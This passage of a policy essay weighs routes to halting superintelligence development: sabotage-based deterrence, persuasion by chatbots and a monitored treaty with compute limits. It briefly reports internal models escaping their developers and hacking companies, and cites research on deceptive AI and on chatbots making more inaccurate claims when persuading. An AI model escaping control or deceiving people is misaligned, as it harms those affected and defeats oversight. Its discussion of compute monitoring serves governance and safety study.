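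MAIM requires governments to actually fear a rival's AI project, as well as to have good reason to. Wildeford and Delaney think leaders might not be sure enough of the danger to risk war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and that many American security analysts already understand the argument. They assume that Chinese analysts do too. Their answer is plausible for spying and for preparing cyberattacks, which need little justification. It is less convincing for the higher steps of escalation, where a head of government would have to believe the analysts.

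### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes an attempt even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. He thinks it would only delay the project, since developers can restart from a saved version and no attack is likely to reach all of their hardware. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

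A delay may not be much of a deterrent when the prize is permanent security or world dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, made a related point: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Let p be the chance that a project gets through in spite of sabotage, G the gain from success compared with stopping, and C the cost of trying. A state that cares only about the average result will go ahead if

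p × G > C

If G is 100 and C is 2, sabotage has to work at least 98% of the time to deter the state. If the attacker raises C to 30 by threatening wider punishment, a 70% success rate is enough. These invented numbers illustrate why Abecassis expects MAIM to depend on threats against things other than AI, and to carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. He concedes that political leaders are often averse to risk and might decline a gamble that looks good on average.

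Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival carries on. The rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance at any cost.

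This is a fair defence of MAIM as better than an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that sabotage would be decisive, because a rival that spends more and takes longer may still build superintelligence. A better answer is mutual restraint. The United States gives up much less by stopping if China stops too, and Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI. If shared restraint reduced G from 100 to 10, with C still at 2, sabotage would need to work only 80% of the time. A believable offer to stop together might be nearly as effective as a threat of wider war.

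### A red line that may come too late

Recursion is also a difficult red line to enforce. Abecassis calls it the latest point at which a state could react, because permissible automation, such as AI that writes software, might be very close to a decisive weapon. AI also takes over research gradually, so developers could move towards recursion in steps too small for any one of them to seem to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of the process.

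On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Abecassis worries that it could take only days to weeks. Nobody has tested either estimate, and a threat of sabotage that depends on the slower one offers no protection if the faster one is correct.

Proponents argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Judges, for example, apply laws that require people to be "reasonable". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has seemed eager to test the exact threshold.

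The nuclear example can also be used against Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American warning, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, as a reason why China might not dare to attack an American AI project. If the threat is credible enough to deter attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on the data centres where a recursion is under way. The vague line that held would then be the American one against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change. They think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and its sabotage as self-defence, just as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but norms would have to change before the recursion starts.

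Sabotage also depends on knowing what a rival is doing, which *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) considers harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The proponents had said that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying may give states that information at first, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as remarkably lax, but it won't if labs tighten security as the stakes rise.

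Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. If so, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis wants earlier lines from the start, such as limits on advanced chip fabrication or on the concentration of computing power in data centres. These would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits. The remaining disagreement is largely about the order of events, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to inspection, while Abecassis thinks deterrence can't work until there is something to inspect.

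### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear launch unmistakably crosses a line. The victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them. The victim's own weapons will survive and will almost certainly hit their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and everybody understands all of this in advance. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and that the other three are doubtful.

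Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is wrong because MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, as MAD does. It resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state that sabotages a project early doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who is behind it.

The reply addresses attribution and survival, but pre-emption depends as much as retaliation does on seeing the danger in time and being able to stop it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who defended the original paper, agreed that poor visibility and the uncertain effect of an attack make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thought neither problem was serious while security was terrible and there were few frontier data centres, but that states would eventually have to address both.

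A formal model of the race clarifies what is at stake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares it with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, D is the damage from nuclear war and I is the initial cost of acting. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed about 12 for acting to be worthwhile if π is 90%, but 910 if π is 10%. When both sides can reliably retaliate, neither has much reason to strike, so both can wait.

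In the model's race to AGI, waiting isn't safe for the follower. A leader who succeeds dominates everyone else, and a leader who loses control ruins everyone. The follower has no credible second strike in either case. The model simply assumes total dominance, which Wildeford and Delaney dispute. But if the assumption is roughly correct, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM shouldn't be judged as a copy of MAD, because MAIM is meant to stop the leader before it reaches AGI. A state that tries sabotage and fails would then have no other deterrent to fall back on.

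### How likely MAIM is to work

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, which causes some of the confusion about it. Delaney's review separates the two and breaks the forecast into three claims about a case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. The roles could be reversed, and Russia might have even more reason to attack because it has less chance of competing.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70%, since he expects China's awareness of what AI can do to grow greatly in the coming years, though its establishment may still find it hard to take futuristic talk of total dominance seriously.
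2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60%, since the strategic logic seems strong but a government may find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start.
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. This also gets about 60%, because Americans would strongly prefer a settlement to a major war, though hawks might prevail.

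Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures give a chance of about 17% that China's sabotage causes the delay but the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That is two cases of a damaging attack with no settlement for every three in which the threat works as intended. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them would alter the result considerably, but they are still useful for showing that MAIM can fail even after the sabotage has succeeded.

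Delaney thinks that whether governments should want MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chances of solving alignment, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates. Someone who considers alignment nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some physical strikes to get that pause.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. They also found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, unless they faced the prospect of that rival gaining a decisive advantage. They thought this exception applied especially if the rival's best AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. This gives some support to recursion as a red line,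 because it might be the only development frightening enough to make a government act. But if Abecassis is right about speed, the government would become willing to act at about the time it became too late for action to help.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and block violations. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) question whether states need the threat of sabotage at all. They model two states that each choose to race or to pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider an uncontrolled superintelligence bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each will pause out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, and the ability to sabotage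 a cheat might provide some of that trust. If they fear each other more than catastrophe, both race.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, although they think it is growing. That leaves a role for MAIM. But MAIM was designed for the states that most fear their rival, and those states also have the most to gain from continuing despite the sabotage.

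### A way to buy time

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. Treating MAIM as temporary is sensible, because it alone falls short of a decisive intervention in at least two respects.

Software sabotage wouldn't hold back every dangerous project. A country would sabotage a rival mainly to keep it from pulling ahead, so two countries that advanced towards superintelligence side by side would have much less reason to sabotage each other, even if neither could control what it was building. Hendrycks and Khoja also count a high risk of losing control as grounds for sabotage, but a government taking the same risk at home is poorly placed to object and may not want to draw attention to it.

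Today's frontier projects are vulnerable to sabotage because they need enormous data centres full of scarce hardware, but this vulnerability may not last. Developers might later spread training across many sites or move it underground. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could deliberately resist MAIM by hardening its projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination about red lines.

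MAIM is more promising as a route to an agreement. Two governments that can each disrupt the other's project have a reason to negotiate, and they can use sabotage to enforce the agreement if one of them cheats. Delaney argues that both sides in such a standoff would benefit from better verification, because without it each is under pressure to break out first. However, governments could also use the delay from sabotage to build hardened data centres. These would take a lot of time and money to build, and negotiators would need to reach an agreement before they were complete.

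## The view that evidence and persuasion can change what people decide

A halt can be negotiated only if officials on every side want one. Three proposals aim to bring that about. Companies and researchers could show people what AI systems can already do. AI could help people reason better about public questions, whatever conclusions they reach. Or a campaigner could use chatbots to persuade large numbers of people to support a particular policy. Critch and Paul Christiano hope that demonstrations will work, but nearly all the experiments test chatbots that argue for a policy.

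### Demonstrations

Critch prefers demonstrations because he thinks the case for forcibly shutting down other projects wrongly assumes that one group must do the whole job. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

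One reader objected that this only moves the problem. Most people who consider a pivotal act, the reader argued, do so because they see no way to make the United Nations or anyone else care, and "humanity should regulate AI" is not a plan. Another reader argued that a shock such as COVID-19 changes officials' priorities without making them wiser, so someone who already had vaccine factories and trial designs ready could have won approval much faster. By the same reasoning, a demonstration is most useful to people who have already drafted the law they want.

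Christiano took a similar position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), where he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. Aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk. They could also take up the spare resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these contributions would have to be decisive on its own.

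Christiano also expects evidence to arrive before the worst danger. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hide their abilities. An AI that could design nanomachines would therefore come after others that had done something slightly less impressive. Yudkowsky worries that an AI will deceive its makers only once it is very capable, but Christiano thinks researchers can study that kind of deception before then.

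Christiano's other argument compares force with ordinary political influence as unlikely routes to the same policy. A lab powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. To prefer force, one must be extremely confident that politics will fail. Christiano grants that a policy success on this scale would be historically unusual, but he puts its probability well above Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances of survival. The argument doesn't show that political influence is likely to work, but it is a good reply to Yudkowsky, because someone who expects almost certain death should not ignore a route with a modest chance of success.

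Christiano is not very hopeful about it himself. He does not expect a strong consensus about catastrophic AI until such systems already pose a meaningful risk every year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave humanity a 50-50 chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. A demonstration that comes late enough to convince people must therefore still leave them time to act.

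In July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally escaped and hacked companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Christiano now uses such accidents as evidence in his arguments. Accidents have an advantage over staged demonstrations because the company has no obvious motive to arrange them. When AI companies warn of danger, critics accuse them of hyping their products to raise their valuations and of inviting regulation that would favour the dominant firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the accusation but says it is reckless to ignore employees who have seen unreleased models. Outside testers could help settle such doubts.

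A demonstration can also make officials want the technology more. They would fear a rival having an AI that can break into any network, but they would also want one themselves, so the same briefing might lead one government to propose a treaty and another to increase its AI budget. To avoid this, the demonstration would have to show that the developers themselves could lose control of the AI, which is harder to show safely than what the AI can do.

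There is a little direct evidence about how people respond to the argument itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more. But the audience had chosen to attend a science book talk, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more, so a sceptical minister might respond very differently.

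### What chatbots can do to opinions

In a typical persuasion experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of ten points does not mean 10% of people changed sides.

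In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking with an AI had weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the change was still there two months later. Much larger experiments have followed, many of them led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on hundreds of political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would sign real petitions.

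| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect of the AI | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 76,977 UK adults, 707 issues | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month |
| AI against expert persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 4,055 people, ten UK policies | 12.9 points, against 7.3 for human persuaders | 1.9 points after five to ten months, against 0.4 for humans |
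| Giving to charity from a £1 bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 2,888 people | 21 pence more than the control group, against 7 pence for canvassers | No detectable effect on a new donation about 4.5 months later |
| Signing a petition (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 14,779 UK adults, eight petitions | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed, in two studies | A single act, so nothing to fade |

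The 56 human debaters in the second experiment had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Many of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

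When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human speed and length, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. In the 2025 experiments, too, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. An AI told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than one told only to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point.

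Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation. Today's chatbots can out-argue the best human debaters, but they apparently do it by supplying many relevant claims rather than through a deep model of the listener's weaknesses. So an AI can be a superhuman persuader in a limited sense without the insight into people that worried him. A much more capable system might still discover a worse form of manipulation, and nobody can test this yet.

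In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised and interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results may differ because the American study was smaller or because opinions on those issues were more entrenched.

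Elections are probably a harder test of persuasion than policy questions, because people know the candidates and identify with a party. David Rand and colleagues published such a test in *Nature* in December 2025. They studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and ran further experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each American talked with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversation slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate and had a stronger effect on people who opposed that candidate, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which real campaigners might not disclose.

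Changing people's minds also does not necessarily get them to act. In the petition experiments, how much a condition shifted opinion was essentially uncorrelated with how many signatures it produced. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

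For a campaign to restrain AI, the result about signatures may be the more useful one. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so the campaign needs more people who will act on that view, and a ten-minute conversation might prompt some to do so. But signing a petition takes little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants to talk to the chatbot, and they warn that it would be difficult to get such attention from the general public.

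### Persuasion and truth

In the 2025 experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims in the most persuasive settings, which matters to anyone who hopes AI will improve public reasoning. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to argue with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

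False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. An honest campaign might therefore lose little persuasive power by checking its facts, provided it had plenty of true things to say.

Listeners would not force it to be honest, however. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match) with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Instructions to be truthful don't fully solve the problem either. In the election experiments, the models had instructions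 to be fact-based, yet those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Whether AI makes public debate better or worse depends largely on the people who train and deploy it. Ordinary political advocacy is often misleading too, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chatbots need only improve on what they replace. Better debate would be worth having, but it would not by itself stop a dangerous project, as Yudkowsky argued about a scientifically literate GPT-4 on Twitter. Well-informed people can still disagree about the risk or want their own country to win.

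The companies that a campaign against AI development would restrain also supply the most persuasive models, and they can decide which positions those models will argue for. But their control is limited, because small open-weight models can also be made persuasive. In 2025 researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive replies from one such model, which raised its effect from about six points to about nine, as good as a leading commercial model from the previous August. If a campaign can do that cheaply, so can its opponents, and their chatbots may undo much of what the campaign's chatbots achieve.

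### From a shift in opinion to a vote

In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI. With human persuaders, the figure was 24% to 34%, depending on the group. A simple calculation can apply these rates to the United States Senate, where overriding a presidential veto takes 67 of 100 votes. Suppose that 45 senators favour a law to halt large training runs and 55 oppose it. Suppose also that every opponent has such a conversation and responds as the participants did, while no supporter changes sides.

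votes in favour = supporters + opponents × share converted = 45 + 55 × 0.48 ≈ 71

That would be enough. Human persuaders, converting 24% to 34%, would reach only 58 to 64 votes. But the average effect of the AI shrank to about 14% of its original size after five to ten months. If conversions faded in the same proportion, the law would have about 49 votes by then:

45 + 55 × 0.48 × 0.14 ≈ 49

The timing of the vote would therefore matter about as much as the quality of the argument. The assumptions also strongly favor the chatbot. Senators answer to parties, donors and voters, they have advisers who can point out flaws in an argument, and a recorded vote has more serious consequences for them than moving a slider in a paid survey. The 48% also includes anyone who would have changed their answer without being persuaded.

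An AI's speed is of little use for persuading Congress, because a few human lobbyists could talk to all 535 members. At 14 minutes each, the median length of the conversations, that would take about 125 hours. Getting a meeting and a fair hearing is harder. Speed matters much more with the public, but so does the number of people reached. If half the public opposes a halt and the chatbots reach one opponent in ten, a 48% conversion rate would change the minds of 2.4% of the public at first, and about 0.3% would still be persuaded after ten months. Campaigners could repeat the conversations, but nobody has shown how well repetition preserves the effect.

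Even 71 senators would not stop a project on their own. The House would also have to override the veto, and the law would have to limit training itself, since a duty to report incidents or publish safety plans lets the training continue. An agency would then need inspectors, access to data centres and the power to switch off a cluster, and the rules would have to survive in court. Companies might move work abroad, and foreign projects would be unaffected unless their governments also acted. Persuading one legislature therefore falls well short of the first of the three tests for a decisive intervention, which is whether it reaches every dangerous project.

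### What moved opinion in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The public was uneasy about AI. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that in a November 2025 poll for Edelman, 32% of Americans were confident about AI and 17% wanted more of it in everyday life.

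By far the biggest single event was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, in September 2026. He left because he believed that neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He wrote that his colleagues thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post was viewed more than 100 million times within days, whereas a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views. Fortune (2026) judged that the reach and the political climate were different, but that the argument was not obviously so. If so, how well evidence and argument persuade people depends partly on timing, which campaigners can prepare for but can't control.

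Democrats loudly demanded regulation that week, but The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes how much is being spent to influence them. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, opposes many such rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival fund that supports regulation. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law. In late 2025 he seemed to benefit from the publicity, but the fund's Democratic arm went on to spend millions against him, and he lost his primary. Public anger at AI companies clearly wasn't enough for him to win, though money may not have decided the race.

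The companies kept building AI through all of this. Axios described them as going full speed ahead even as they practically begged for regulation or a global pause. In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development and also released Claude Fable 5, a model significantly more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of Coxon's resignation. By mid-October, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI and six companies had signed a White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Safety Newsletter*. Neither step halts development, though talks may lead to something stronger.

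The American government briefly held back finished models. It ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days of the model's release on 9 June, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reported. The government lifted them on 30 June, and users everywhere regained access the next day. It also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. So a government can act within days when it wants to. But restricting who may use a model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted at most about three weeks.

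The midterm elections in November made strong AI laws more likely, although Hashim (2026) found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The new majority will start with oversight, and Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Legislation will be slower because the president can veto bills, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. That wait could take up most or all of the time Yudkowsky thinks is available.

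Voters came closest to slowing AI development through local rules on data centres. More than 30 ballot measures to restrict them passed in November, without any new federal law. The bank Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. Elon Musk responded to the ballot results by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Local campaigns had often focused on who pays for the electricity rather than on extinction, so the most effective argument for limiting AI may have little to do with superintelligence. Such limits leave existing clusters running, though.

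## The view that a monitored international agreement can stop development

An international agreement could cover the existing clusters and foreign projects that local and national rules miss. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty of fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They thought it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist. A shorter conference version in 2026 kept the same limits.

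The halt would have no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment research and a cautious, globally monitored project. The agreement would therefore have to stay in force for as long as the research took.

### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development happens there. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would track chips and inspect data centres, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit alone, but only for thirty days. Other countries would have a reason to join, because only members could run large groups of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else.

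The limits would apply to the total FLOP used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, grant access to its data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, except for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Models that already exist when the agreement starts could be trained further with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

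These limits are strict. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum compute they permit, and even Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the maximum. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the other three that ban large training runs set looser thresholds, between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

The draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside a monitored site. The unit is the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Any linked or co-located group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. If 16 chips run at 40% of their rated speed, they deliver

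16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time that 16 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this point | About 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Maximum for further training of an older model | About 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Maximum for a new model | About 5 years |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the speed. Under either set of assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the monitored range fairly easily but could not practically train a new model of the forbidden size. The limit is less of an obstacle to modifying an existing model.

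Governments would then have to find existing chips. They could require owners to report them, check the reports against sales records, interview people who build data centres and investigate suspicious electricity use. Under the draft's timetable, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. They would reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, then spend up to two years on the rest. But the draft's articles require a complete register within 120 days, which this timetable would not meet.

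New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that China has its own emerging supply chain, but they still think monitoring production is feasible.

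At declared sites, companies could keep running existing models, such as current versions of ChatGPT, but inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so restricting those connections would help. Inspectors could also watch the site with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

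Finally, states would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would continue. Officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, a small enough group to follow. They are less confident that officials could detect a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

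### Better algorithms and the 16-chip limit

The research ban may look like an optional extra, but the chip limit wouldn't last long without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the five years that 16 chips need to match a 10^24 FLOP run would shrink as follows:

time needed after n years = 5 years / 3^n

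The job would take 20 months after one year of progress, about 200 days after two years, and about 67 days after three. To keep the original margin, the technical body would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five, then about two, then less than one. By that point it would be regulating individual chips, and eventually it would have to regulate consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

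A ban that only slowed progress would still help a great deal. If leaks, permitted research and secret work together improved algorithms by 20% a year, then after ten years 16 chips would still need about 290 days. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such jump.

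This is also an argument against delay. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, then by August 2027, about 19 months after Kimi K2.5's release, a developer could match it with a 10^24 FLOP run. An agreement that kept the 2025 limit would then allow new models as capable as some it was meant to prevent, though developers could train them only with approved techniques and under supervision. The limits can be adjusted, and negotiators would probably have to start with lower ones.

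Another assumption has held up less well. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could advance the creation of superintelligence. AI agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. If running an existing model can produce better algorithms, inspectors must know what people are using it for as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues say that controls on use would be more invasive, and that it is unclear how difficult they would be. This seems to be the biggest problem with adopting their text today.

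### How ready the monitoring is

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Each could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the rest.

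Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a small, loyal team. The technical methods are less mature. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states could get around the on-chip and off-chip checks until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a competent state cheating in secret. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the estimate appeared in 2024.

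Baker and colleagues also consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. That scale suits an agreement about frontier projects, but it is far above a limit of 16 chips.

Human inspectors can partly make up for immature technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include surprise visits and the destructive testing of sample hardware, are not yet feasible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, combines inspectors with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. An AI inspectorate could copy the cameras and seals quickly, but working out from outside a chip what it is computing is harder, and the IAEA has never had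 to do it.

Two papers address that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The record provides raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need to analyse it to see whether the use was legal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing verification on exported American chips, for example through video inspections of foreign data centres. This would help enforce export rules now and give inspectors practice before a treaty exists.

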